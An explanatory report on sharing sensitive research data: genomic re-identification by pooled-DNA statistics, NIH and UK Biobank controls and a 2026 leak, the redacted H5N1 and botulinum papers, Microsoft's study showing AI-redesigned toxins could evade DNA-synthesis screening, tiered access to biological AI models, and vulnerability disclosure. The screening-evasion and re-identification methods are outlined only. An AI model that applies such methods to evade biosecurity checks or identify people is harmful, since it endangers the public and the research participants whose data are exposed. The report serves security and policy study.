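*D* is positive when Ann is closer to the pool. For example, if *P* is 0.30, *M* is 0.31 and Ann has two copies of the letter, *D* is 0.70 − 0.69 = +0.01. If she has none, *D* is 0.30 − 0.31 = −0.01. A single SNP is almost worthless as evidence, so the test combines all *s* of them:

*T* = mean of *D* ÷ (standard deviation of *D* ÷ √*s*)

If Ann isn't in the pool, the positive and negative values roughly cancel and *T* stays near zero. If she is, her DNA shifts the pool's allele frequencies slightly toward her own at every SNP.

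In a pool of 1,000 people, at SNPs where the letter has a frequency of 30%, Ann shifts the average by only about 0.0003. Chance alone makes the pool differ from the population by about 0.01, roughly 35 times as much. But averaging over 50,000 independent SNPs divides the chance variation by √50,000, or about 224, which makes Ann's shift about six times as large as the remaining variation. For a pool of *N* people and *s* independent SNPs, this ratio, *T*, is roughly 0.9 × √(*s*/*N*), assuming perfect measurements and an exactly known reference population.

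| People in the pool | *T* with 10,000 SNPs | *T* with 50,000 SNPs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.1 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 2.9 | 6.4 |
| 10,000 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| 100,000 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

A *T* of about 4.8 would occur by chance about once in a million tests of people outside the pool. In more realistic simulations, Homer and colleagues needed at most about 25,000 SNPs to reach that level for someone whose DNA made up 1% of a pool, and 50,000 could be enough for someone whose DNA made up 0.1%.

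They also tested the method on real DNA. In blends of 41 and 47 people, they identified every contributor, with no false positives. This still worked when each person supplied only about 0.2% of the DNA. In blends of two people, the contributors' close relatives also tested positive, so an attacker might be able to use a parent's DNA instead of Ann's.

An attacker must already have a person's DNA profile, and learns only that the person was in the pool. But if everyone in the pool has schizophrenia, that reveals the person's diagnosis.

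When the paper came out in August 2008, NIH moved pooled results from its open pages to controlled access. For the next ten years, a researcher who only wanted to compare one frequency with her own had to apply much as if she wanted the genomes. In November 2018 NIH reopened most pooled results but kept the controls for studies that institutions designate as sensitive, such as those of small isolated populations or stigmatized conditions. This distinction was reasonable because people are harder to detect in larger studies, as the table shows, and by then many studies were far larger than those of 2008. The original restriction was stricter than the risk required for large studies, but NIH could not have recalled published results if it had underestimated the risk.

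### Delays and approvals

For honest researchers, the main drawback of controlled access is the time it takes. *Practical Barriers and Ethical Challenges in Genetic Data Sharing* (2014) surveyed 80 people who had used dbGaP. On their first application, 30 received the data in under three months and another 30 in three to four months. People who had applied before didn't get it noticeably faster. Institutions also differed on whether the work needed ethics approval. Thirteen users went through a full ethics review, while 12 worked at institutions that required none.

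*Barriers to accessing public cancer genomic data* (2019), which describes the experience of a group at the University of California, Santa Cruz, reports that simple applications take two to three months on average and complicated ones take up to six. A request to a Canadian partner took more than six months and needed approval from Canada's finance ministry. Most agreements last a year, after which researchers must report their progress and apply to renew.

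This is still quicker than the six to nine months that a Census project takes, and refusals seem uncommon. *Data sharing in clinical trials* (2017) reports on two large NIH cancer-screening trials that also accept applications for data. Between 2012 and 2016, reviewers approved 199 of 215 requests for one and 214 of 240 for the other, mostly refusing projects that the data couldn't support. Neither collection is part of dbGaP. dbGaP's approval rate may well be lower, because its committees also have to enforce many different consent restrictions.

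The committees are a bottleneck. In a worldwide survey, *Achieving Procedural Parity in Managing Access to Genomic and Related Health Data* (2024) found that 17% of them received more than 100 requests a month. Some 41% required a unanimous decision, while 11% let a single member process a request. For 71% of members, the work wasn't in their job description. A committee with that workload can check whether a project fits the consent forms but can hardly investigate whether an applicant's colleagues share passwords.

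### NIH's rules of 2025

NIH tightened its security requirements in January 2025. Institutions must now attest that the systems where they keep copies of controlled genomic data meet NIST SP 800-171, a federal security standard written for contractors who handle controlled unclassified information. The standard has requirements for security measures including logins, encryption and records of who opened which file. Institutions certify their own compliance. The standard is designed mainly to keep intruders out, so it does less to stop an approved user from leaking the data.

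In April 2025 NIH also barred institutions in "countries of concern" from its controlled-access repositories. The countries are China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela. The ban makes it harder for their governments to obtain Americans' genomes through a university, but a geneticist in Shanghai who doubts an American result can no longer test it on the original data.

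That December, NIH (2025) asked for public comment on a proposal to put all of its controlled-access data under one set of rules and revise its policy on sharing genomes.

The rule most relevant to AI came in March 2025, in NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025). It classifies generative models trained on controlled data, including their weights, as data derivatives. Researchers may train such models if NIH approves the use, but they may share them only with collaborators who are also approved users, and they must delete them when the project ends. They may not paste controlled data into a public chatbot.

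The reason, as NIH explained in a related notice, is that a model may memorize and leak its training data. Training adjusts the weights until the model predicts the training records well. The model can predict common patterns, such as high blood pressure in older patients, by learning a general rule, but it may predict an unusual record better by storing its details. Someone who prompts the model with a patient's birth month and rare operation might then get back that patient's diagnoses.

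A large model has plenty of room to memorize individual genetic profiles. A profile of half a million SNPs fits in about 125 kilobytes, while a billion weights at 16 bits each take up two gigabytes, enough for 16,000 such profiles. Models store data much less efficiently than that, and having room doesn't mean that a given model has memorized anyone, but its developers can't easily prove that it hasn't.

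Even a model that never reproduces a record can reveal who was in its training data. If it predicts Ann's genome much better than a similar model trained on other people, she was probably included. Homer and colleagues made the same comparison using pooled DNA instead of a model.

NIH's rule therefore closes a gap, but it makes published models harder to check. An outsider who suspects that a disease-prediction model is wrong can't test it without becoming an approved user and a collaborator. The model may no longer exist after the project ends, although researchers can renew a project to keep theirs.

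### UK Biobank's downloads

UK Biobank, a charity that holds health and genetic data on 500,000 British volunteers, has tried both downloads and a hosted platform. From 2012 it let approved researchers download data with names and other direct identifiers removed. Their institutions signed a contract to keep the data secure, not share it, and delete it when the project ended. Projects could last up to three years.

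More than 4,000 projects had received copies of UK Biobank's data by mid-2024, according to its June oversight report (UK Biobank, 2026). About 1,500 institutions had been allowed to download data, and about 700 had failed to confirm that they had deleted it. The contract let UK Biobank audit deletion, but the committee still had to recommend in 2026 that it begin risk-based audits.

Journals often require authors to publish their analysis code, and some researchers accidentally published participants' data with it on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Geekweek's *Alarm wokół UK Biobank. Badacze mogli przypadkowo publikować wrażliwe dane zdrowotne* summarizes an investigation that The Guardian published in March 2026. One file listed hospital diagnoses and their dates for more than 400,000 people, with each person's sex and month and year of birth. With one volunteer's permission, the journalists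 used only the volunteer's birth month and year and the details of a major operation to find a matching record. UK Biobank sent about 80 legal notices in the second half of 2025 to have files removed, but some copies survived elsewhere.

UK Biobank replies that it knows of no case in which someone identified a participant without the participant's help. This is only partly reassuring, because anyone who secretly identified a participant would have little reason to tell UK Biobank.

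### A platform without an exit check

UK Biobank opened a cloud platform to all its researchers in 2021 and made it the normal route to the data in 2024. Researchers now had to analyze the data there, and software blocked them from downloading the files UK Biobank supplied. They could still download their own results, which they needed for their papers, but nobody checked whether a file labeled as results contained people's records. In March 2026, *Annex 4 UK Biobank*, by the campaign group medConfidential (2026), pointed to the apparent lack of such checks.

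On April 14, an anonymous researcher told UK Biobank that its data were for sale on Xianyu, a Chinese marketplace owned by Alibaba. Staff found more than 160 listings that mentioned UK Biobank or similar collections. Most offered help with analysis or results that were already public, but three appeared to offer participants' records. One advertised tables of data on all 500,000 volunteers, including their coded diagnoses.

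UK Biobank believes that in all three cases someone altered the data on the platform and then exported it. According to the hospitals, a postgraduate had borrowed a colleague's login in one case, and a temporary hospital employee had used a registered researcher's account in another. The third case remains unexplained. Staff had traced a screenshot in the listing to one hospital's project, but the dataset behind it had been supplied to a different one.

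The listings contained tables but no genome sequences. UK Biobank had never allowed anyone to download the sequences, and that restriction may have protected them, but they also fill petabytes and would have been hard to smuggle out anyway.

Alibaba removed the listings, and UK Biobank believes nobody bought the data. This is uncertain, because the oversight committee relied heavily on statements from the hospitals that it couldn't verify. UK Biobank's own contractor also obtained an extract of participants' records linked to one listing, so at least one copy was available to someone who asked.

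UK Biobank suspended the whole platform on April 23 and notified 28,582 researchers. Some said they would miss thesis deadlines. By May 22, 158 of the about 425,000 volunteers whom UK Biobank could contact had confirmed that they wanted to withdraw.

UK Biobank had been developing an automated check since 2025, and estimated that checking everything by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff. In *UKB-RAP* (Collins, 2026), the charity's chief executive, Rory Collins, set out a plan to reopen in phases from September, at first without any downloads, then with limited manual checks, and by early 2027 with an automated system.

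The reopening was delayed. Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) reported on November 13 that an outside security firm had approved the platform, as Collins announced on October 22, but that UK Biobank was still waiting for permission from the government and the bodies that control national health data. The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) advertised a December 16 briefing on a "staged reopening".

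### What controlled access prevents, and what it only punishes

An application process keeps out people without institutional backing and stops honest researchers from using data in ways participants never agreed to. Withholding a file from download, as UK Biobank did with its sequences, also prevents most people from copying it. The system's other safeguards depend on punishment after a leak.

A data holder can punish a leak only if someone notices it and traces its source. UK Biobank was much better at tracing leaks than noticing them, because staff could use the coded identifiers in a screenshot to find the project that had received them. Its routine monitoring missed all the listings, and the committee's independent risk expert thought UK Biobank might never have found them without the tip.

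UK Biobank also banned the hospitals it held responsible. A ban is a serious penalty for a professor who needs the database for years of work, but it probably means little to a temporary employee. It also shuts out colleagues who did nothing wrong.

Even small risks add up when many projects hold copies of the data. If each of 4,000 projects had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking its data, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁰⁰, or about 98%. Stricter vetting can reduce the risk from each project, but keeping the number of copies small reduces the overall risk more.

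A hosted platform keeps genomic data under control only if someone also controls what leaves it. HDR UK's *How to strengthen health data research following the UK Biobank incident* counts around 100 secure data environments in Britain. Most limit what researchers can take out, but no mandatory standard requires them to.

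## What happens when a paper appears without its dangerous part?

NIH and UK Biobank had application forms, committees and contracts in place before anyone asked them for genomes. Scientists who cut a dangerous detail from a single paper rarely have such a system. They may know what to remove, but not who should see it, who decides, or how a critic could obtain it.

### The H5N1 papers of 2011 and 2012

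In 2011 two laboratories reported mutations that let H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam sent his team's paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin sent his to *Nature*. NIH supported both studies. That autumn the US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, to review the papers.

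The board advised the journals to publish the findings but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work. It intended some people to still have access to those details. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist on the board, said in WGBH's *Bird Flu Studies Mired in Export Control Law Limbo* (2012) that the government had led members to expect a way of sharing them with "individuals who had a need to know". In December officials promised to try to build a secure system for scientists and health officials preparing for a pandemic.

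Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire* reports that the editors of both journals wanted to see how genuine researchers would get the missing details before they agreed to redact anything. No system for providing those details existed. John Steinbruner, an arms-control scholar, had studied a similar scenario about five years earlier and realized that the government would have to build one.

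In *Restricted Data on Influenza H5N1 Virus Transmission* (2012), Fouchier's team gave a practical reason for wide access. Laboratories that monitor bird flu could look for the same mutations in circulating viruses, and finding them should trigger stronger control measures. Limiting access to a short list of approved experts would hinder this, because the people who test poultry for flu work in many countries and most of them would not be on the list.

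When the board met again on March 29 and 30, 2012, officials told members that a selective system wasn't possible, partly because of export-control law. The exemption for openly published research probably didn't cover details that a journal had deliberately left out, so sending them to a laboratory in Vietnam might have required a license, even though publishing them openly would not have.

The board reversed itself, voting unanimously to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's (NSABB, *Findings and Recommendations*, 2012). It explained that the revised papers did not seem to provide information that would immediately enable misuse. It also cited new evidence that knowing the mutations could help surveillance. *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*, from the news service of CIDRAP, an infectious-disease center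 at the University of Minnesota, noted that the board did not describe this evidence. MDedge reported that Fouchier had told a meeting in February that his virus was less transmissible and less dangerous than early press reports had suggested.

The papers, the evidence and the available choices had all changed since the board's first advice, so its vote doesn't show that it preferred full publication to a working system of limited access. The loss of limited access as an option strongly influenced the decision, according to Homeland Security Consultancy (2012), a blog that reposted the news.

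Export law still restricted disclosure after the vote. At a conference in London in early April, Fouchier said he couldn't discuss the details because the Dutch government had not lifted its own controls. Later that month Francis Collins, then director of NIH, announced that full publication could go ahead, Medical Xpress (2012) reported. The papers appeared in May and June.

### A toxin without its gene sequence

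The next case began with a sick baby in California. Botulinum toxin, which certain bacteria make, is the most poisonous substance known. Doctors treat the poisoning with antitoxins, which are antibodies that neutralize the toxin. Scientists knew of seven types, A to G, and had antitoxins for all of them. Stephen Arnon's team at the California Department of Public Health found that the baby's bacteria made two toxins, one of which was type B. The other killed mice despite all seven antitoxins, so the team called it type H, the first new type in about 40 years.

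In October 2013, the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published two papers that described a new botulinum toxin but omitted its gene sequence, which the journal normally requires authors to make public. The team planned to release the sequence once an antitoxin existed. David Relman, an NSABB member, thought the approach had merit. In an editorial quoted in CIDRAP's *Scientists find new botulinum toxin, withhold genetic details*, he argued that the H5N1 dispute had shown the need for a way to share information with a limited group without classifying it.

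The journal's editors wrote that federal agencies had approved the arrangement. The following spring, George Korch of the US health department contradicted them in *Clarification Regarding Novel Clostridium botulinum Toxin* (2014), writing that officials had never seen the manuscripts, had no authority to approve them, and had not recommended withholding the sequence. Arnon had decided to withhold it and the editors had accepted his decision, but readers had been attributing it to the government.

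One of the journal's reviewers had advised against publishing the paper without the sequence. The reviewer agreed that immediate release was too risky, but thought the paper had "little value" for medicine or biodefense without the sequence and wanted the team to wait a year or two and then publish everything, according to NPR's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin?* (2014).

NPR also found that Arnon had not shared the bacteria with other laboratories. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) first asked for the strain in 2011. In May 2012 officials from the CDC, NIH, the Pentagon and the FBI met him and asked for it again, so that they could test the government's stockpiled antitoxins. That September an NIH official wrote to him that unless he was prepared to share a live strain, the official would "simply declare defeat". The CDC received the strain in January 2014.

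University researchers had no more success. Andreas Rummel of Hannover Medical School wanted at least part of the sequence so that laboratories could recognize the toxin in patients. He says Arnon told him to search Google for Iran and botulinum toxin.

Eric Johnson, who had studied the toxin for 30 years at the University of Wisconsin, was able to question the team's findings using the published part. In *Validity of Botulinum Neurotoxin Serotype H* (Johnson, 2014), he pointed out that the strain made much more type B toxin than type H, so it was hard to tell which had killed a mouse. He also asked whether the team had checked that its antitoxins worked. Combinations of antitoxins had protected mice in the team's own experiments, which led him to suspect a hybrid of types A and F. He was largely right about the structure, but he couldn't test the idea without the strain or the sequence.

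Within a year of receiving the strain, the CDC found that the antitoxin in the national stockpile protected mice, as NPR's *Worries About Unusual Botulinum Toxin Prove Unfounded* (2014) reported. Robert Tauxe of the CDC compared the toxin to scissors on a pocketknife. The blades resembled type F, but the immune system recognizes the handle, which resembled type A, so existing type A antitoxin worked. Scientists at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sequenced the strain themselves. They published the genome on December 11, 2014, a week before the NPR report, in Gonzalez-Escalona, Thirunavukkarasu and colleagues (2014), *Draft Genome Sequence of Bivalent Clostridium botulinum Strain IBCA10-7060*, with Rummel as a co-author.

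Susan Maslanka and colleagues at the CDC and the University of Wisconsin published the full results online in June 2015 and in print the next year. Maslanka told CIDRAP that the Californians might have missed this because they had used an older, less potent military antitoxin, though she called that explanation a guess.

Arnon's alarm had some basis. He and others calculated in *The Novel Clostridial Neurotoxin Produced by Strain IBCA10-7060* (Fan, Barash and colleagues, 2019) that the standard antitoxin is much weaker against this toxin than against type A, and that one vial might not be enough for some patients. His team published the complete genome in 2021.

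### Did the secrecy delay the correction?

Withholding material almost certainly delayed the finding that existing antitoxin worked, although withholding the bacteria mattered more than omitting the sequence. The CDC needed the strain for the tests on mice and nerve cells that established this, and about 11 months passed between the strain's arrival and the announcement of the result. If Arnon had handed over the strain at the May 2012 meeting and the tests had taken as long, the CDC would have had its answer around April 2013, six months before the papers appeared. The papers might then never have described the toxin as untreatable.

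Many researchers in the field agreed that earlier sharing could have shortened or prevented the episode, according to a *Science* news story excerpted in AMICOR's *As new botulism threat implodes, more questions* (2015). The sequence would also have helped, because researchers could have seen the hybrid structure and known which antitoxin to try first.

The condition for ending the secrecy was also badly chosen. Arnon's team was waiting for an antitoxin, but the government already had one in its stockpile. Nobody could find this out because the team kept the bacteria to itself while it waited.

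Redacting the paper did not have to lead to any of this. The editors said they had expected reputable scientists to get the strain and the data, but they had made no arrangement to ensure it. A state laboratory was also poorly placed to keep the sequence secret. California's public-records law let anyone request it, and Arnon told the editors that his team had deleted sensitive emails and kept the sequence off its hard drives.

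In a commentary on the case, Paul Keim, a former chair of the NSABB, wrote that he thought the journal had been right to publish the warning without the sequence. But he argued that other laboratories should have received the strain sooner, perhaps even before publication, and the sequence under a confidential agreement. Secrecy can also help a scientist stay ahead of competitors, so Keim suggested giving such data to a "non-conflicted third party" or setting a date for its release.

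### The Paraphrase Project

A decade later, a team led by Microsoft did roughly what Keim had recommended. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether a customer is asking for part of a known toxin or pathogen. In late 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann began studying whether AI could help a customer get around these checks.

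A protein is a chain of amino acids folded into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. AI design tools can change many of the amino acids while trying to preserve the shape, much as a paraphrase changes a sentence's words but keeps its meaning. The team used freely available tools to generate thousands of versions of a toxin. Most of them might have escaped the screening software, according to Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat*. The team worked in simulation, so it did not show that the redesigned toxins would still be poisonous.

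Before *Science* published their paper in October 2025, Wittmann, Horvitz and colleagues privately alerted DNA companies, biosecurity groups and policymakers, and spent ten months working with them on improved software. They delayed publication until the repair was in wide use, as security researchers often do with software flaws.

After the repair, the team still had to decide how much to publish. It consulted government agencies and biosecurity organizations, and some wanted full openness so that the work could be reproduced, while others urged restraint, according to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*. The data and code were both evidence and a hazard, because a checker needs the redesigned sequences to confirm that the software missed them, but an attacker could use them to look for ones that still get through.

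The team arranged for the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit, to control access to this material. The material falls into several tiers, from low-risk summaries through sensitive technical data to the most critical software. Applicants state who they are, where they work and what they want to do. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and approved users sign an agreement with nondisclosure terms.

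Under the arrangement, IBBIS can release material once the danger has passed, and another trusted organization can take over if IBBIS can no longer run the program. The team gave IBBIS an endowment to fund the program indefinitely. Microsoft believes this is the first time a leading journal has formally endorsed tiered access to manage dangerous information.

An approved user can check whether the screening software missed the sequences, but can't learn from the files whether the proteins work. Testing that would mean making suspected toxins, which few people should do just to check a paper. The threat might turn out to be smaller than it looked, as with type H, but the software was worth repairing either way.

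### Access in the three cases

The table compares what each arrangement let outsiders do. For H5N1, it describes the board's first advice, which nobody carried out.

| | H5N1, as first advised | Type H toxin | Paraphrase Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| See | Approved scientists and health officials | Only the finders and their partners until 2014, then the CDC and other vetted laboratories | Applicants whom the IBBIS committee approves |
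| Probe | The same people | Readers could criticize the published tests, but critics couldn't run new ones before 2014 | Approved users, with the data and code in their tier |
| Reproduce | Approved laboratories equipped to handle the virus | The CDC, once it had the strain | Approved users, on a computer |
| Report | Officials never settled the terms | The CDC contradicted the finders in print | Within the nondisclosure terms |

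IBBIS has a clear advantage over Arnon's arrangement because applicants don't have to ask a competitor for access. Its value to critics will depend on how many requests the committee grants and how long it takes. The CDC waited more than two years for the strain, but then published a result that embarrassed the people who had supplied the strain.

The nondisclosure terms presumably protect the sequences and don't stop anyone from saying that the paper is wrong. But it may be hard to show that the paper is wrong without revealing something about the sequences. A user who concluded that half of the supposed toxins were harmless could publish that figure, but readers would want to know which ones, and naming them would help an attacker find the rest.

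### Tiers for biological data and AI tools

Two proposals from early 2026 would set access rules in advance, so that scientists don't have to invent them for each paper. The first is from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological security, and covers AI models trained on biological data.

*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) sorts these tools into four levels of risk. A model that predicts whether two proteins will interact belongs in level 1. Level 4 might include a model trained on the genomes of dangerous pathogens and validated with new laboratory data on how different variants behave.

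The rules also depend on how people access the model. A developer that hands over the code, data and weights loses control of the model. If the model stays on the developer's computers and people use it through an online connection (an API), the developer can monitor requests and cut off a suspicious user, so this kind of access requires lighter checks.

| Risk level | Who may have the full model | Who may use it through an API |
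|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Identified users with a relevant affiliation | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Such users with a reason to use it | Identified users with a relevant affiliation |
| 4, high | Such users with a specific project that requires it | Such users with a reason to use it |

A developer might check an institutional email address to identify a user. It could confirm the user's reason by holding a video call, looking at identity documents and searching for the person's publications. For a specific project, it could ask for grant documents or speak to a colleague. These checks are looser than the ones DNA companies apply to their riskiest orders, because a model supplies only information, while DNA is physical material.

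Hosted access would let a skeptic try new inputs and see whether a model performs as well as its makers claim. But to find out whether the makers had tested the model on examples it was trained on, the skeptic would usually need the training data. Carter and Butchello want developers to accept peer review and reproducibility as legitimate reasons for access "whenever possible". But a skeptic who wants to spend a few weeks testing someone else's level 4 model may have no grant or formal project.

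The second proposal restricts the data instead. Bloomfield, Black, Crook and colleagues published "Biological data governance in an age of AI" in *Science* in February 2026. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a commentary by a University of Virginia academic, describes the five Biosecurity Data Levels they proposed, which they modeled on laboratory biosafety levels. Most data would stay open. The controls would apply mainly to new data on viruses, especially data that link genetic changes to how easily a virus spreads, how sick it makes people, or how well it evades immunity. The H5N1 papers contained findings of this kind.

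Bloomfield and colleagues argue that withholding such data would limit what AI models can do. Two large biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2, performed worse on tasks involving viruses when their developers left out viral data. This is good evidence that the data matter, but the same gap would presumably hinder someone using the models to design a vaccine. The controls would do little to restrict data already in print, including the H5N1 mutations, which anyone has been able to read since 2012.

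### Who gets in, and who chooses the custodian

Carter and Butchello acknowledge that the usual signs of a legitimate scientist favor people at wealthy, established institutions over those at newer or poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. A virologist at a two-year-old institute in Ghana, for example, might have few publications and no institutional email address. An automated check would reject her, but a person could call her and ask about her work. One of the experts they interviewed wanted human reviewers for this reason.

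With hosted access, she also wouldn't need a powerful computer or the skill to install the model. But a person has to spend time on each call, and there is little time for that during an outbreak. Bloomfield and colleagues recognize that rapid sharing during an outbreak conflicts with tiered access. Fouchier's argument about surveillance applies here too, since the laboratory that first meets a dangerous virus may be one no committee has heard of.

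The University of Virginia commentator, who sits on promotion committees, objects that these committees have only recently begun to give academics credit for releasing software and models openly, and that most would give little credit for a restricted release. Running a hosted model also costs money for years. These pressures are more worrying because developers would often rate their own models under NTI's framework. An academic who needs an open release for promotion and has no budget for hosting has two reasons to choose level 1.

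NTI's framework also lets developers decide who may use their models. A developer who receives a request from a rival or a critic would be in Arnon's position. Carter and Butchello would like shared platforms to handle more of these decisions, which would help if the platforms were independent of the developers.

After the type H papers, Arturo Casadevall, a journal editor and NSABB member, joined several other editors in calling for a national board to advise on which findings to publish. He told NPR that it was still unclear how scientists who needed the withheld information would get it. A government could address this by holding the information and providing it to them itself, but the H5N1 case suggests that its export laws might restrict sharing with scientists abroad.

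In the Paraphrase Project, the researchers devised the access system with IBBIS and paid for it with an endowment, and *Science* accepted the plan. The endowment gives IBBIS some independence because it doesn't have to please Microsoft to get next year's money. But Microsoft's account doesn't specify who appoints the committee. Another research team could pick a custodian that was unlikely to give the team's critics access. Journals could prevent this by choosing the custodian themselves and letting rejected applicants appeal to someone whom neither the authors nor the custodian had picked.

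## Can a flaw be kept secret only until it is fixed?

Microsoft's team held back its paper until DNA companies had repaired their screening software. Security researchers have worked this way for decades and call it *coordinated vulnerability disclosure*. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use. The finder privately tells the product's maker (the *vendor*), allows time for a repair (a *patch*), and then makes the flaw public.

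### From private report to publication

Suppose a researcher discovers that a malicious photo can take over a popular phone. She sends the vendor a technical description, often with a short program that demonstrates the flaw. The vendor acknowledges the report, reproduces the problem and judges how serious it is. Its engineers write and test a patch, which users install. The researcher then publishes the details so that other researchers can check the patch and other vendors can look for the same mistake in their own products.

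If the vendor ignores a researcher's report, she can go to a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* explains that staff first try to verify a report, and may turn it down if the flaw is minor or they are short of time. Otherwise they contact the vendor and plan to publish 45 days after their first attempt to reach it.

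In October 2000, CERT/CC announced a 45-day limit on keeping flaws secret (CERT/CC, 2000). Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, staff publish at that point even if no patch exists. They may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, or later if fixing it requires changing a technical standard or a core part of an operating system. When the rule was new, Alan Paller, a security educator, objected in *Government Technology* that "the bad guys don't need 45 days".

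Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used products, gives vendors 90 days to patch a flaw before publishing the details. If a patch arrives in time, the team waits another 30 days so that users can install it. A vendor can get a 14-day extension if it commits to releasing a patch within that time. The limit drops to seven days if attackers are already using the flaw. The table applies the ordinary rules, which Google Project Zero (2019) set out and has since updated.

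| When the patch arrives | When the details come out |
|---|---|
| Day 60 | Day 90 |
| Day 85 | Day 115 |
| Day 100, within an agreed extension | Day 120 at the latest |
| Not by day 90, and no extension | Day 90 |

### What a deadline does to the bargaining

For over a decade, Google's researchers let vendors set the timetable. Many fixes took more than six months, and some never came. A vendor had to pay its engineers to write a patch, while its customers bore most of the risk of waiting and didn't know about it.

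A deadline gives the finder control over disclosure, because the details come out unless the vendor persuades her to wait. A fixed rule also saves her from arguing over every flaw. Google Project Zero lists only 10 extensions beyond its normal rules in 2,103 cases. If a vendor says it won't issue a patch, the team makes the report public as an ordinary bug, so the vendor can't dismiss a serious flaw and still expect it to stay secret.

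The case for fixing a flaw quickly depends on how likely attackers are to find it too. If the chance is 3% a month, it rises to about 9% over three months and 31% over a year. If it is 20% a month, it rises to about 49% and 93%. Nobody knows the true rate for a typical flaw, though Project Zero considers rediscovery common enough to plan for. AI tools that find flaws will probably raise the rate, which would make long embargoes riskier.

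Publishing an unpatched flaw also helps attackers. Project Zero thinks it helps them only a little, because its reports usually cover just one step of an attack, and anyone able to supply the other steps could probably find another way in. This is plausible for phones and browsers, where an attacker often has to combine several flaws, but less so for a flaw that works by itself.

### Do deadlines speed up repairs?

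In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) compared how long vendors took to patch public flaws with how long they took to patch flaws that were still private. Disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment.

A reanalysis of their data from 2001 to 2003 is less encouraging. The Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) found that publicly disclosed flaws went unpatched for longer. The blog's author suspected that finders keep the worst flaws private and vendors fix those first, so he fitted a model that accounted for severity and concluded that privately reported flaws took 35% longer to patch on average.

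He seems to have read his result backwards. In this kind of model, a positive figure means that the patch comes sooner, so his estimate implies that vendors patched privately reported flaws at a rate about 35% higher. The result also changes with the year. For a flaw of average severity, his figures imply faster patching after private reports in 2001 and 2002, but after public disclosure in 2003. The model explains little of the variation and doesn't refute Arora and colleagues, but their result looks less secure than its frequent use in policy arguments suggests.

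Project Zero's own, more recent record covers 1,927 flaws it reported between February 2015, when it introduced the extension, and July 2025. Vendors patched 1,629 of them (84.5%) within 90 days and another 238 during the 14-day extension, leaving 60 that became public without a patch. The team reports a success rate of 96.9%, which counts patches released during the extension as meeting the deadline. One vendor's response time fell by 40% over seven years.

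These figures are much better than the old six-month waits, but there is no comparison group. Project Zero acknowledges that some vendors have prioritized its reports over others that had no deadline. Part of the gain may therefore have come from making other users wait longer for fixes to flaws that less prominent researchers had reported.

Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute studied 473 flaws that attackers had exploited. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* reports their conclusion that publishing attack code before a patch gave criminals a head start without making companies hurry. This finding is compatible with Project Zero's record, because a threat to publish can make a vendor work faster even if carrying it out mostly helps attackers.

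### Spectre and Meltdown

An embargo is harder to manage when many companies must repair the same flaw. In June 2017 Project Zero told the chip designers Intel, AMD and Arm about flaws later named Spectre and Meltdown. The flaws could let a program read passwords and other data in memory it was not permitted to access. Other researchers had found them independently.

The usual 90 days would have ended around the start of September. Google moved the date to January 9, 2018, because chip designers and operating-system makers had to develop their fixes together. Wccftech's *Intel in Hot Water for Hiding Meltdown & Spectre Bugs from Government Officials* reports that the date moved twice, first to January 3 and then to January 9.

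The chip designers learned of the flaws first, followed by makers of operating systems, such as Microsoft and Apple, and then by cloud companies and computer manufacturers. Intel (2018) told Congress that it had bound its customers to secrecy until January 9. Those customers reportedly included Chinese companies that learned of the flaws before the US government did, according to Nextgov's *Senators vexed by slow pace of Spectre/Meltdown disclosures* (2018). TechTarget's *Meltdown and Spectre disclosure suffered "extraordinary miscommunication"* (2018) reports that even Google's own incident-response team learned of them 45 days after the chip designers did.

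US-CERT, the federal team that warned the country about computer threats, learned of the flaws from the news on January 3, as did CERT/CC. According to Silicon Republic's *Intel explains Meltdown and Spectre strategy to US authorities*, Google's parent company had left it to the chipmakers to tell governments. Intel planned to brief them shortly before the planned disclosure date. It argued that nobody had exploited the flaws, and that telling more people would have raised the risk of a leak without producing patches any sooner.

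Intel's argument is reasonable for people who write patches but weaker for those who have to install them, such as a hospital that must test new software before restarting its equipment. The chairmen of two congressional committees made this objection in the Senate Commerce Committee's *House and Senate Leaders Request Follow Up on Spectre and Meltdown Vulnerabilities*.

Work on fixing Meltdown and Spectre exposed the flaws before their planned disclosure. SecurityWeek's *Tech Giants Hit by Meltdown, Spectre Respond to Lawmakers* explains that outside experts noticed operating-system developers preparing patches for what looked like a critical processor flaw. Google published on January 3, six days early. Microsoft has a program that warns qualified governments five days before a disclosure, but that warning would have been due on January 4, a day after Google published.

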